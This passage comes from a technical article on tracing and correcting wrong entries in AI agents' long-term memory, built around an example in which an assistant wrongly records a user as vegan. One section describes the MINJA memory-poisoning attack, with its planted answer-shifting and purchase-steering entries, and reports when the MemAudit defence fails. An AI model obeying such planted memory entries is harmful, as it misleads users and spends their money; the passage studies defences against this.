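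An operator can make future logs more informative by varying how many entries the agent retrieves and by including relevant ones that it seldom uses. In Behnam's test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, this raised the share of entries whose value could be determined from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On LoCoMo, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. These values are averages over many requests, but Ines has complained about a single request, which the auditor can investigate by experimenting directly.

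### Removing entries and running the agent again

Counterfactual removal means running the agent again without a given entry to see whether its output changes. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the assistant accepts the fish restaurant when it reads the set of entries *S*, and 0 if it refuses. In the example, either E2 or E3 alone is enough to make it refuse, and E4 has no effect. The value of *v* is 0 with all three entries and 1 with none.

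The simplest form of the test, called leave-one-out, removes one entry at a time. The assistant still refuses without E2, because it reads the rule in E3, and it still refuses without E3, because it reads in E2 that Ines is vegan. Removing E4 doesn't change the answer either, so all three entries score 0. An auditor who ran only this test would wrongly clear E2 and E3, the two entries that caused the refusal.

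Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove that this happens whenever two harmful entries can stand in for each other, and call it the "redundant-harm blind spot". Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Imagine that the entries enter an empty context window one by one. Each entry's contribution is the change in *v* at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

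*ψ*<sub>*i*</sub> = average over all orders of [ *v*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*<sub>*i*</sub>) ],

where *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of entries that come before *i*. Three entries can enter in six orders.

| Order of entry | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2, E3, E4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| E2, E4, E3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| E3, E2, E4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| E3, E4, E2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| E4, E2, E3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
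| E4, E3, E2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −½ | −½ | 0 |

Whichever of E2 and E3 is added first changes the assistant's response from acceptance to refusal, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each therefore gets a value of −1/2, and E4 gets 0. The values add up to −1, the whole difference between the assistant with its memory and without it.

With three entries, an auditor could get the same result by also removing them in pairs. That becomes laborious with ten entries, which form 45 pairs, and it fails if three entries contain the same error. Calculating exact Shapley values takes one run for each possible subset, which is 8 runs for three entries and 1,024 for ten. Yang and colleagues therefore sample random orders of the entries. According to their error bound, about 300 orders are enough to estimate all ten values to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. Those 300 orders could still require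 running most of the 1,024 subsets. If the agent's output varies from run to run, each subset also needs repeated runs.

The auditor must also decide whether the agent may search its memory again after an entry is removed. If it may, another entry can replace the removed one. With E3 gone, the search might return E5, which names Green Table as Ines's regular lunch place, and the result would then reflect the swap of E3 for E5. Yang and colleagues keep the retrieved set fixed, which isolates the entry's effect on this particular answer. Repeating the search instead shows how the agent would behave if somebody deleted the entry.

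Their system, MeClear, uses leave-one-out only to screen out entries that clearly help. It then ranks the rest by estimated Shapley value and removes the worst entry, then the worst two, and so on, rerunning the agent each time to see whether the answer recovers. In Ines's case, removing E2 alone doesn't improve the answer, but removing E2 and E3 together does. In a test with harmful entries planted in ten stores of long dialogues, MeClear identified 85.9% of those entries and restored 82.3% of the failed tasks. Leave-one-out restored about 57% of the tasks, so it is a reasonable start when reruns must be limited, as long as the auditor doesn't take a score of 0 as proof that an entry is harmless.

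A high share of the blame doesn't prove that an entry is false either. If Ines had asked for a noisy bar, the true entry E4 might have caused a refusal, and removing it would have changed the answer. Yang and colleagues hide harmful entries for the current request instead of deleting them, because an entry that harms one task may be essential for the next. Removing entries also can't identify one that should have been retrieved but wasn't. The auditor can test for this by adding the missing entry to the context window.

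### Combining removal with a search for contradictions

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that doesn't depend on the single failed answer. Its method is meant for cases where an attacker has planted entries in the agent's memory and the agent has already used that memory to do something harmful. For each harmful event, the method removes the retrieved entries one at a time, reruns the agent and records how much the harm decreases. This is a form of leave-one-out testing, so it has the same blind spot.

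The method then compares all entries in the store with one another. A small language model trained to detect contradictions gives each pair a weight *w*, and a second measure, *sim*, expresses how similar the two texts are. The anomaly score of an entry *m* is the sum over its neighbours *n* in the store:

anomaly(*m*) = Σ *w*(*m*, *n*) · *sim*(*m*, *n*).

An entry that contradicts many others on the same subject gets a high anomaly score. The auditor rescales the removal and anomaly scores, ranks the entries by a weighted sum of the two (0.6 for removal and 0.4 for anomaly), and deletes those at the top.

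Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, an attack that lets an outsider plant entries just by talking to the agent. In the question-answering task, the planted entries contained a rule to shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer whenever the word "food" appeared. In the shopping task, they steered requests for a toothbrush towards one brand, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the purchase. The table gives the attack's success rate before the audit and after each version of the method had deleted entries.

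| Task and model | Before | Removal only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

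Deleting the same number of entries at random had almost no effect, and deleting those that the agent retrieved most often did little more. The combination clearly adds something, but with a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded, so a user who doesn't know the right weight in advance can expect a much smaller benefit. The paper also reports the 10% for DeepSeek as 0% in another table, for what seems to be the same setting.

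The method also stops working abruptly as planted entries become more common. When they made up 20% of the store in the question task, the audit removed the attack almost entirely. At 25%, between 40% and 70% of attacks succeeded after the audit. In the shopping task, the sharp decline came between 15% and 24%, and at 24% the audit brought no improvement. Tan and colleagues explain that when planted entries are this common, removing one leaves others that do the same harm, and entries that agree with one another no longer look anomalous.

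Ines's memory is beyond that limit, because E2 and E3 are two of its five entries and they agree. Suppose the comparison includes the superseded entry E1, "Ines eats fish but no meat", and the model finds that it conflicts with both. If each conflict counts as 1, E1 has an anomaly score of 2, while E2 and E3 have 1 each, so the correct entry would look the most suspicious of the three. A contradiction shows that at least one of two entries is wrong or out of date, but the number of entries on each side is poor evidence about which one, especially if one was derived from another.

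### Working backwards from the answer

A wrong answer does not always come from a wrong entry. *MemDoctor* examined an assistant that remembers photographs as well as text and runs on a small, four-billion-parameter model. The assistant answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly. The researchers traced 394 of these failures to the stage where they began by replacing the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checking whether the answer became correct. Retrieval accounted for 34%, writing for 18% and updating for 10%. The remaining 38% began at the answer stage, where the model had the evidence but misused it. Only the writing and updating failures, about 110 of the 394 (28%), came from a fault in the store itself.

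That tracing required the correct answers, which an auditor seldom has. *MemDoctor* therefore proposes a procedure in which the model that built the memory checks its own work from the answer back to the writing of the entry:

1. **Answer.** The model lists up to four facts that the question needs and names the retrieved entry that states each one. If the facts are all there and lead to the answer it gave, it reports no error. If they lead to a different answer, the fault lies in answering.
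2. **Retrieve.** The model looks for any missing fact among the entries that the search ranked too low to pass on, down to rank 50. A fact it finds there points to retrieval.
3. **Update.** The model reads earlier versions of the entries. A fact that it finds only in an earlier version was lost in an update.
4. **Write.** If the fact is in none of these places, the model blames the writing of the entry and writes it again from the source turn. No other step reads the original conversation.

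The software accepts a claim about a fact only if it can find the evidence in the entry or image that the model names. These separate steps proved necessary. In an early version, the model read the whole record of a failure and named the faulty stage in a single call. It named the answer stage in 74% of 215 failures, and its repairs recovered 32% of the answers, compared with 31% for answering again with more analysis. A first version of the stepwise check recovered 60%.

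To find out how errors spread through a memory, the researchers planted errors in entries behind questions that the assistant had answered correctly. They then replayed the rest of the dialogue, with all its later updates, and asked the questions again. A replay can change an answer even if no fact has changed, so they ran each case again with a control edit that only reordered the sentences in the same entries. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the error.

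| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry omits the fact | 130 | 28% | 3% | 25 points |
| Entry states a wrong value | 133 | 45% | 2% | 43 points |
| Later update loses the fact | 11 | 45% | 0% | 45 points |
| Similar but irrelevant entries ranked first | 320 | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

The result for wrong values ("distortions" in the paper) has a 95% interval of 35 to 53 points. The result for update losses is based on only 11 cases, and its interval is 17 to 80 points. The control runs and repeated questions showed that 55 of the 267 wrong answers also occurred with the control edit or were due to chance variation.

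Distorted entries raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in the memory held the correct value, but by 10 points when other entries or images still supported the right answer. Ines's assistant is in the first situation, because the only other entry about her diet is not in use.

In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the assistant quoted the altered entry as its evidence. An agent's account of its own sources is generally weak evidence, but here it would have led an auditor to the altered entry. This reliance on the altered entry also explains why the model has such difficulty diagnosing its own errors. When it looks for an entry that supports its answer, it finds one and treats the answer as sound.

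The researchers next gave the model 247 failures caused by planted errors and, from the second round on, told it that its answer was still wrong. Within five rounds it named the right stage in 67% of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62%. The 67% is a lenient measure, because a case counted if the model named the right stage in any round, and there are only four stages. In rounds two to four it named the answer stage about 60% of the time, and writing became its most frequent diagnosis only in the fifth. For distortions alone, it named the right stage in 57% of cases. When it wasn't told that anything was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the distortions.

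Omissions are easier to notice than wrong details because they leave a gap. In one planted case, an entry said that a warehouse near an airport cuts delivery times "by a significant amount", and the question asked by how much. The model accepted its own vague answer, but a separate check found that the entry gave no figure, and the original turn gave it as 20 to 40%. If the entry had given a wrong figure, such as 50%, the check would have found nothing missing.

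The procedure can also wrongly attribute an error to an entry. On a second benchmark, some questions required a total over several sessions, and the model often listed the total itself as the fact it needed. No entry contained the total, so in 18 of 22 such cases the model attributed the error to a failure to record the total.

In ordinary use nobody marks which answers are wrong, so the model has to check all of them. In the main test, *MemDoctor* repaired 94 of the 467 wrong answers and broke 44 of the 1,244 correct ones, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. At the same rates, about 20% repaired and 3.5% broken, it would break more answers than it repaired for any assistant that already answered more than about 85% of questions correctly. Auditing only after a complaint avoids most of this risk, because the auditor then examines only answers that somebody has reason to doubt.

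### Errors on which the memory agrees

Without Ines's complaint, the backward check on her lunch would end at its first step. The decision depends on what Ines eats, E2 states that she is vegan, and the refusal follows from that. The model would report no error. It would not look at E1 or reopen turn 14, because it reads earlier versions and source turns only when a fact is missing.

A better model would not solve this. If Ines really had become vegan on 3 March and told the assistant in turn 14, the assistant would have written the same E2, retired the same E1 and derived the same E3, so the text of the memory would be identical. Any check that reads only that text must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. *MemDoctor* therefore leaves such errors as an open problem that probably requires a signal from outside the memory.

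Either occasion for a search can supply that signal. A routine inspection compares entries with the conversation, which differs between the two cases at turn 14. On 24 March the signal is Ines's statement that she eats fish. The auditor can conclude from this statement and the removal test that E2 and E3 are both wrong and both helped cause the refusal, but cannot tell from their equal shares that one produced the other.

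## Finding when the entry went wrong and from which turn

The removal test did not show whether E2 produced E3 or E3 produced E2. If the store keeps provenance, the auditor can find out with two lookups. E3's record lists E2 as its parent, and E2's record points to turn 14, the order for the colleague. The auditor then knows when the entry went wrong, from which turn and how.

The auditor also needs a rule for where to stop. *MemDerive* (2026), a test of agent memory over changing data, places a failure at the item that is wrong even though all its inputs are right. E3 is wrong, but so is its input, E2. E2's own input, turn 14, correctly records what Ines ordered, so the error began when the model wrote E2. An auditor who stopped at E3 would have found a real fault, since E3's rule overstates the fact, but the next consolidation could derive the same rule from E2 again.

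### Entries that were once correct

An entry's original source turn explains its present text only if nothing has changed the entry since. *MemTrace* includes a report on Mem0, compiled by a model from traced failures, that describes several correct entries spoiled by later updates. One entry recorded that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown. An update turned it into a note about improving at tennis with a new racket and dropped the place of purchase. Another entry recorded that a man named Dave had been to a car show "last weekend". When he mentioned a different show, the system changed the entry to "last Friday", so the second visit replaced the first. A third entry kept its text about an artwork made "last week", but its date moved from August to October. The researchers warn that the report may contain small inaccuracies.

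To find when such an error began, the auditor needs the write time and source turn for every version of the entry. The error entered with the first version that its sources don't support. The auditor has to compare the date fields as well as the wording, because in the artwork case the wording didn't change.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method for undoing the effects of bad entries. To find where to start tracing, it first checks the deletions, updates and merges in the faulty entry's history. If one of them failed, the trace starts there. Otherwise, it starts at the step that produced the entry. If the log doesn't contain that step because the entry is older than the log, the trace starts at the entry itself.

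Entries that draw on several turns take more work to trace. For "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the auditor has to look for a turn that mentions the move, another that mentions the job and a third that gives the job as the reason for the move, and may not find the third.

### Halving the history

If the entries have no records but somebody has kept old copies of the memory, the auditor can still date the error by bisection, a method programmers use to find the change that broke a program. The auditor starts with an early copy that is correct and a late copy that is wrong, and checks the one halfway between them. If that copy is wrong, the error entered with it or before it; otherwise, the error came later. Each check halves the remaining range, so *n* possible dates need at most ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ checks, or nine for 365 daily copies.

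Suppose Ines's assistant records no provenance but saves a copy of its memory every evening from 1 February to 24 March. The auditor checks each copy for a current entry describing Ines as vegan.

| Check | Copy saved on | Calls Ines vegan? | Error entered between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 February | No | 27 February and 24 March |
| 2 | 11 March | Yes | 27 February and 11 March |
| 3 | 4 March | Yes | 27 February and 4 March |
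| 4 | 1 March | No | 2 and 4 March |
| 5 | 2 March | No | 3 and 4 March |
| 6 | 3 March | Yes | 3 March |

Comparing the copies from 2 and 3 March then shows that E2 is new and that E1 is no longer in use. This gives the day but not the turn, so the auditor still has to read that day's conversation. Saving copies more often narrows the search while adding few checks. An agent that writes 20 entries a day and saves a version after each one has 7,300 versions after a year, and bisection needs at most 13 checks to search them.

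The auditor has to choose the question carefully, because asking when the memory began to require vegan restaurants would lead to 10 March, the date of E3. A program can search the text of all 365 copies in moments, so bisection saves effort mainly when a person has to read each copy or the agent has to run on it. The agent's behaviour can vary between runs, however, so a check that relies on running it may give the wrong result. If each check is right 95% of the time, all nine checks in the bisection are right only 63% of the time.

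Ordinary requests are also a poor check because an error can disappear from the model's normal answers and still remain in the memory, or still bias the model towards the wrong answer. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Errors Become Memories*, where they planted errors in 144 invented conversations with two small language models and followed them over later turns. An auditor who runs the agent on old copies should therefore ask directly about the disputed fact.

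Bisection assumes that an error stays in memory once it has entered. Suppose someone had deleted "Ines is vegan" on 4 March and a consolidation had restored it from an old summary on 9 March. The third check would then come out "no", and the search would end at 9 March. The memory did go from right to wrong that day, but the error originally came from turn 14, six days earlier. Checking every copy avoids this problem if the text is quick to search.

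Some systems make the versions easier to search. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a new version after every write and attaches a short description of what changed. Searches run over these descriptions rather than the full copies, so an auditor could look for the change that concerned Ines's diet. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (2025), which covers map-building agents, also records whether a change was an attempt to repair a conflict. This helps when a repair introduced the error.

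In *HoMe* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the software saves a version of the memory files after every session, and an agent follows these versions forward. When the system answers a test question wrongly, the agent checks whether the retrieved text contained the necessary fact, and then whether the final memory does. If neither does, the agent finds the session in which the user stated the fact and reads what that session changed in the files. If the fact was saved, the agent follows later changes to those files until it reaches the session that damaged or deleted the fact. This procedure works even if an error comes and goes, but the agent has to find the source session first.

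Another agent uses the diagnoses to rewrite the memory software. After six rounds, the score on one benchmark rose from 0.650 to 0.704, while a smaller gain on a second benchmark could have been chance. These results are indirect evidence that the diagnoses are useful. The main experiments do not measure how often the diagnosing agent identifies the right session.

### Searching the transcript for a lost source turn

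An operator may have kept the conversations but no links from entries to turns. The auditor then has to search the transcript, with the entry's own text as the obvious query. A keyword search for "vegan" finds turn 14 if Ines used that word, but misses an order with "no animal products". A search by embeddings can find both, along with many other turns about food. The two kinds of search can be combined by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each turn *d* the score

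score(*d*) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> 1 / (*k* + rank<sub>*v*</sub>(*d*)),

where rank<sub>*v*</sub>(*d*) is the turn's place in the results of search *v* and *k* is a constant, often 60. Only the places count, because the raw scores of the two searches are not comparable.

*MemTrace* measured how well such searches recover source messages. Each query consisted of a question that a memory system had answered wrongly and the correct answer. The table shows the share of the true source messages that appeared in the first eight results.

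| Dataset | Keywords | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 78.5% | 79.8% | 89.9% |
| LongMemEval | 70.3% | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| RealMem | 34.9% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| All three | 61.2% | 63.8% | 70.3% |

Combining the searches helped on every dataset, but the combined search still missed about three in ten source messages. The low figures for RealMem may be partly due to its longer messages. Without the right answer in the query, the combined search found 59.5% of the source messages, and adding the system's own wrong answer raised this to 62.2%. A wrong answer can still contain useful names and details. These queries differ from the text of an entry, which often repeats words from its source, so a search for E2's origin might do better or worse.

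A failed search doesn't show that the agent invented the entry, because a search can miss evidence that is present. *EvalMem* (2026), a method for diagnosing memory systems, measured this for searches of the memory itself. On LoCoMo, a simple diagnostic search found 70.2% of the evidence that was present. Repeated searches by question, time, name, paraphrase and keyword, also guided by the original evidence, found 95.6%.

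A search can also return a turn that seems right but isn't the source of the entry. Suppose Ines had asked on 20 February whether a vegan café near her office was open late, and the assistant had written on 11 March, "Since you're vegan, I've picked Green Table." Both turns may match "Ines is vegan" more closely than the order for her colleague does. The February turn would suggest that the model had exaggerated Ines's interest in vegan food, so the auditor would never look for other cases in which it had confused two people. The March turn is worse because it seems to confirm the entry, even though the assistant wrote it based on E2.

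The write time rules out the March turn, since a source can't be later than the entry it produced. If the write time has been lost, bisection can find the day, and the auditor only needs to search the turns up to then. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) lists similar confusions for a model that reviews failed searches. The search may return the right person and subject on the wrong occasion, an outdated state, a plan instead of the event, or a general habit instead of a temporary phase.

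Once the auditor has a candidate turn, they can test it by running the memory-writing model on the conversation several times with turn 14 and several times without it. If "Ines is vegan" appears only when the turn is included, that is good evidence that the turn led to the entry. If it never appears, the result means little, because the operator may have replaced the model since March.

This work would be unnecessary if the store had kept evidence separate from claims. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* that storing everything as undifferentiated text leads agents to confuse where information came from. Their system stores raw evidence, search cues and factual claims as separate types, and treats a claim as fact only if evidence supports it.

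### MemTrace: a graph of every operation

Versions show what changed, but not which model call or search caused the change. *MemTrace* records each operation, along with the data it read and produced, in an execution graph. Developers add recording statements to the memory system's code using a tool called smartcomment, which builds the graph *G* = (*V*, *O*, *E*) as the system runs. The variables *V* are pieces of data such as messages, entries, prompts and search results. The operations *O* are steps such as a model call, a search or a filter. The links *E* connect each operation to its inputs and outputs. When an update changes an entry, the graph gains a new version of that variable, so the old text remains visible.

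For Ines's lunch, the part of the graph that leads to the refusal contains five operations.

| Operation | Reads | Produces | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, 3 March | Turn 14 | E2 | Faulty |
| Update, 3 March | E1, E2 | E1 marked as superseded | Reasonable if E2 were true |
| Consolidation, 10 March | E2 | E3 | Overstates E2, which is already wrong |
| Retrieval, 24 March | Request, stored entries | E2, E3, E4 | Reasonable for this store |
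| Answer, 24 March | Request, E2, E3, E4 | Refusal | Follows from the entries |

The method looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation *o* is a candidate if it is faulty and every operation upstream of it is correct. To decide whether it is decisive, one imagines a run *G*<sup>(*o*,∗)</sup> in which *o* produces the correct output and everything downstream of it works perfectly. Let *Z* be 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The operation is decisive if *Z*(*G*<sup>(*o*,∗)</sup>) = 0. If *D*(*G*) is the set of decisive candidates and *t*<sub>*o*</sub> the time at which *o* ran, the target is

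*o*<sup>∗</sup> = arg min<sub>*o* ∈ *D*(*G*)</sub> *t*<sub>*o*</sub>.

In the example, only the extraction qualifies. If the model had written "Ines ordered a vegan lunch for a colleague", E1 would have stayed in force, the vegan rule would not exist, and the agent would have accepted the fish restaurant. The consolidation is also faulty, but it does not qualify because the extraction before it is faulty.

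The imagined run serves only as a definition. Actually repairing an early operation and replaying hundreds of later interactions would be expensive, and a later step might fail for its own reasons. The MemTrace agent therefore judges the operations by reading them:

1. **Choose starting points.** The software searches the raw messages by keyword and embedding, using the question and the right answer. It puts the eight best messages and the question itself on a list that can hold 16 variables.
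2. **Take the earliest variable.** The agent looks up every operation that read or produced it.
3. **Inspect each operation.** The agent sees the operation's name, the developer's comments and its inputs and outputs. It can hide long texts, page through them or search them, which keeps its context window from filling up.
4. **Stop or go on.** If the operation is the earliest decisive fault, the agent reports it. Otherwise the agent adds the outputs that carry the relevant information to the list and returns to step 2, for at most 200 rounds.

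MemTrace follows information forward from the conversation, whereas *MemDoctor* works backwards from the answer. MemTrace can start from the wrong place. In Ines's case, the query would combine a request for a fish restaurant with the right answer, that she eats fish. This is closer to what she said on 1 February than to turn 14. The agent would follow E1 to the update that retired it, and might blame that update. To find the extraction, it would have to notice that the update also read E2 and then look up the operation that produced E2.

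A variant called MemTrace-OBS drops the links. It turns every operation into a block of text, sorts the blocks by time and lets the agent search them for any word or pattern. The agent can then go directly to a suspicious operation, which is useful when the graph is mostly one long chain.

### How often it finds the faulty operation

To test the method, the researchers built MemTraceBench, a set of 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. Two of the systems, Mem0 and EverMemOS, extract memories, but EverMemOS has a more elaborate search, in which a model judges whether the results are sufficient and may search again. The other two are simpler. One retrieves raw chunks of conversation (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and the other keeps up to 32,000 tokens of conversation as a single text. Three annotators labelled each failure independently and discussed cases without a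 majority. They also set aside 67 cases in which the dataset's own answer or evidence was faulty.

The comparison method gives a model the log as one flat text. The table shows how often each method, using GPT-5.4, identified the same operation as the annotators, and its average cost.

| | Flat log | MemTrace | Search variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single long text | 0.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| RAG | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
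| Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| **All 160 failures** | **18.75%** | **38.13%** | **46.25%** |
| Tokens per failure | 1.17 million | 1.88 million | 0.30 million |
| Minutes per failure | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Even the best method named the wrong operation more often than the right one. The flat log was at a particular disadvantage because the logs run to millions of tokens and the researchers kept only the last 600,000. This often cut off the early operations that write memory, so its low score doesn't measure how well a model would do with the whole log.

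Mem0 and EverMemOS gave opposite results because they tend to fail at different points. Mem0's failures more often begin when it extracts or updates an entry, and the agent reaches these early operations by following the information from the source message. EverMemOS makes few extraction errors and fails mostly during retrieval and answering. This suits the search variant, whose agent tends to search for words from the right answer and jump to the last few operations. The Mem0 results are more relevant to someone looking for a wrong entry. On Mem0, the two versions differ by four percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 40 cases, so they are practically equal.

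The results also depend on the model. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini found 14.2% of the faulty operations with MemTrace, 13.1% with the flat log and 9.4% with the search variant. Retrieved entries that looked relevant misled it more easily, so it marked retrieval as correct and wrongly identified extraction as the faulty step.

Knowing the source turn makes the faulty operation easier to find. On the 120 failures from the three systems other than the single long text, MemTrace with GPT-5.4 found 44.17% of the faulty operations. When it was also given the messages that contained the evidence, it found 54.17%. A general description of the memory system alone raised the result only to 45.83%, but both together raised it to 58.33%. The evidence alone also reduced token use from 1.66 to 1.04 million per failure. A store that records source turns could supply some of this evidence without extra work.

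### Using the diagnosis to improve the prompts

An imperfect diagnosis can still improve the system. *MemTrace* ran Mem0 on three LoCoMo conversations, one per round, and traced Mem0's wrong answers. After each round, a model rewrote the prompts of the operations diagnosed as faulty. On the seven remaining conversations, the share of correct answers rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. When the model rewrote prompts without a diagnosis, the share fell to 44.73%.

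That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. Without a diagnosis, the model was given only the final answering step and had to rewrite all three of Mem0's prompts, including the two for writing and updating memory, even though it couldn't see what those two did. Still, the traced version did improve on the original system. But new prompts affect only what the system does from then on. They would make the assistant less likely to confuse Ines with another colleague, but E2 would still be in the store.

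### What the method requires

MemTrace needs the right answer both to find starting points and to judge the operations. The benchmark provides it, and after a complaint the user often can. For example, Ines only has to say that she eats fish. If nobody knows the right answer, the search for source messages gets worse and the agent has no standard for calling an operation faulty.

The memory system must also have been recording at the time, because adding the statements today would not produce a graph of what happened on 3 March. Developers decide which steps to record and how finely to divide them, and the agent can't identify an operation they left out. The researchers merged some closely linked steps because people could not agree on which was at fault. Even so, pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of cases in the first round, so some of the method's apparent mistakes may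 be defensible.

Finally, the method assumes a single decisive fault. Suppose the assistant had also wrongly recorded, from an unrelated conversation, that Ines was allergic to fish. Correcting either this error or the 3 March extraction alone would not change the refusal, so no single operation would be decisive under the definition. The researchers describe an extension that looks for the smallest set of faults that would correct the answer if fixed together, but leave it to future work.

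### Later methods

*EvalMem* checks separately whether the memory contains the fact, whether the search returned it, and whether the model can answer when given the original evidence. One wrong answer can count as several faults, such as a storage fault and an answering fault. Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, retrieval faults occurred in 22.1% of all questions, storage faults in 7.7% and answering faults in 6.5%. The method identifies the stage that failed but not the operation or the date, so an auditor would still need versions or a graph to trace a storage fault to 3 March.

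Work on agents in general suggests that identifying the exact step where a task went wrong remains difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 long records of failed tasks and tests whether a method can find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. The paper's own method retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions to separate inherited errors from new ones. It found the exact step in 24.1% of cases, against 13.2% for the best existing method. The tasks and models differ from MemTrace's, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict MemTrace's results.

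Part of the difficulty is that logs may not record enough to trace the error. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a reader can use a log to tell an error's origin from its later symptoms, such as a refusal three weeks afterwards. It cites an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, which reported gains of up to 76.5% when methods had access to the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. A log of outputs alone would show that the assistant wrote "Ines is vegan" on 3 March, but it would omit the order for her colleague, which is in the input.

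*MemTrace* recommends human review of a diagnosis before anyone acts on it. The review takes far less time than the search did, because the reviewer has only one operation to read. In Ines's case, the reviewer compares turn 14 with a three-word entry.

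## Correcting the entry

Turn 14 shows that the diet E2 records for Ines is her colleague's. How to correct an entry depends on why it is wrong. Ines was never vegan, so the correction has to withdraw the claim for the whole period and restore E1. It also has to keep enough of a record to explain why the agent turned down a fish restaurant.

### The kinds of correction

| Correction | When it fits | What it loses |
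|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the text | A small slip, such as a misspelt name | The old text, and with it the explanation of what the agent did because of it |
| Supersede the entry | A fact that has changed, such as a meeting time | No text, but the history implies that the old entry was once true |
| Delete the entry | Planted or private content | The evidence an auditor would need later |
| Quarantine the entry | Suspicion without proof | The use of the entry, if it turns out to be true |
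| Restore an earlier version | A good entry that a later update spoiled | Anything correct that the update added |
| Rewrite from the source turn | A sound source that the model distorted | Certainty, because the model may make a new mistake |
| Narrow the scope | A claim that holds only for one person, project or situation | Cases in which the wider claim would have helped |

Restoring the earlier version of Mem0's spoiled entry about a tennis racket recovers which store sold the racket, but loses the later fact that the user had improved at tennis, which was also true. Rewriting the entry from the two conversation turns it came from keeps both facts, provided that the operator still has those turns and someone checks the result.

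When an entry has lost a condition, the auditor narrows it by restoring that condition. The entry about Sylas needs the words "after he has just finished a negotiation", and a rule for one code base needs the name of that code base. If the auditor deleted these entries instead, the agent would lose true information.

Deletion can still be the best choice for the agent's next task. Zhang and colleagues, whose puzzle experiment showed how repeated summarising damages a memory, also examined the notes of an agent that shops online. Removing one stored procedure raised the agent's success rate, because the procedure had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying. An auditor could get the same benefit by quarantining the procedure, and could then still study it.

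### Correcting E2

Most simple corrections fail for E2. If the auditor only deletes it, E1 stays out of use, and the agent has no information about Ines's diet. It would then accept the fish restaurant, but might also book a steakhouse. If the auditor overwrites E2 with "Ines eats fish but no meat", the text is correct, but its record still points to turn 14, which doesn't contain that information. Superseding E2 with a new entry dated 24 March would leave a history that wrongly shows Ines as vegan for three weeks.

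The auditor therefore withdraws E2, restores E1 and attaches the vegan diet to the colleague in a new entry, E6. The first version of E1, which was current until 3 March, does not change. The rows in the store with two clocks from the second section now look like this:

| Row | Text | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, version 2 | "Ines eats fish but no meat." | Start unknown, to 3 March | 3 March to 24 March |
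| E1, version 3 | "Ines eats fish but no meat." | Start unknown, no end | From 24 March |
| E2, version 1 | "Ines is vegan." | From 3 March, no end | 3 March to 24 March |
| E6, version 1 | "The colleague for whom Ines ordered lunch on 3 March is vegan." | 3 March, start and end unknown | From 24 March |

E2 has no current row because it was never true. *M*(10 March, 10 March) still gives "vegan", which explains what the agent did that day. *M*(25 March, 10 March) gives "fish but no meat", which is what the memory now holds about 10 March.

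The auditor also adds a note to E2's record: "24 March: Ines says she eats fish. Turn 14 describes her colleague's diet. E2 withdrawn, E1 restored." Without this note, someone who later finds the two reversals can't tell whether they were a correction or a malfunction. The note should stay in the record but be excluded from the agent's ordinary search, because it contains Ines's name and refers to a vegan entry, and a model that summarised it carelessly could repeat the error.

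The auditor can leave out E6 if Ines doesn't expect to order for the colleague again, since the colleague never agreed to have an assistant store their diet. The lunch problem isn't solved yet, because E3 still restricts the agent to vegan restaurants.

### Retiring entries when new evidence contradicts them

An auditor can make such a correction by hand after a complaint, but when facts change often, the software has to retire old entries itself. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In a simulation repeated with 50 random seeds, an agent had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks, and partway through, the tool that worked changed without notice. In a second version, programs processed real data files. A separate benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, supplied stated facts, some of which replaced earlier ones. The first two columns of results show the share of tasks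 that succeeded while the change was in full force, and the last shows the share of correct answers.

| Memory policy | Simulated tools | Real files | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | – |
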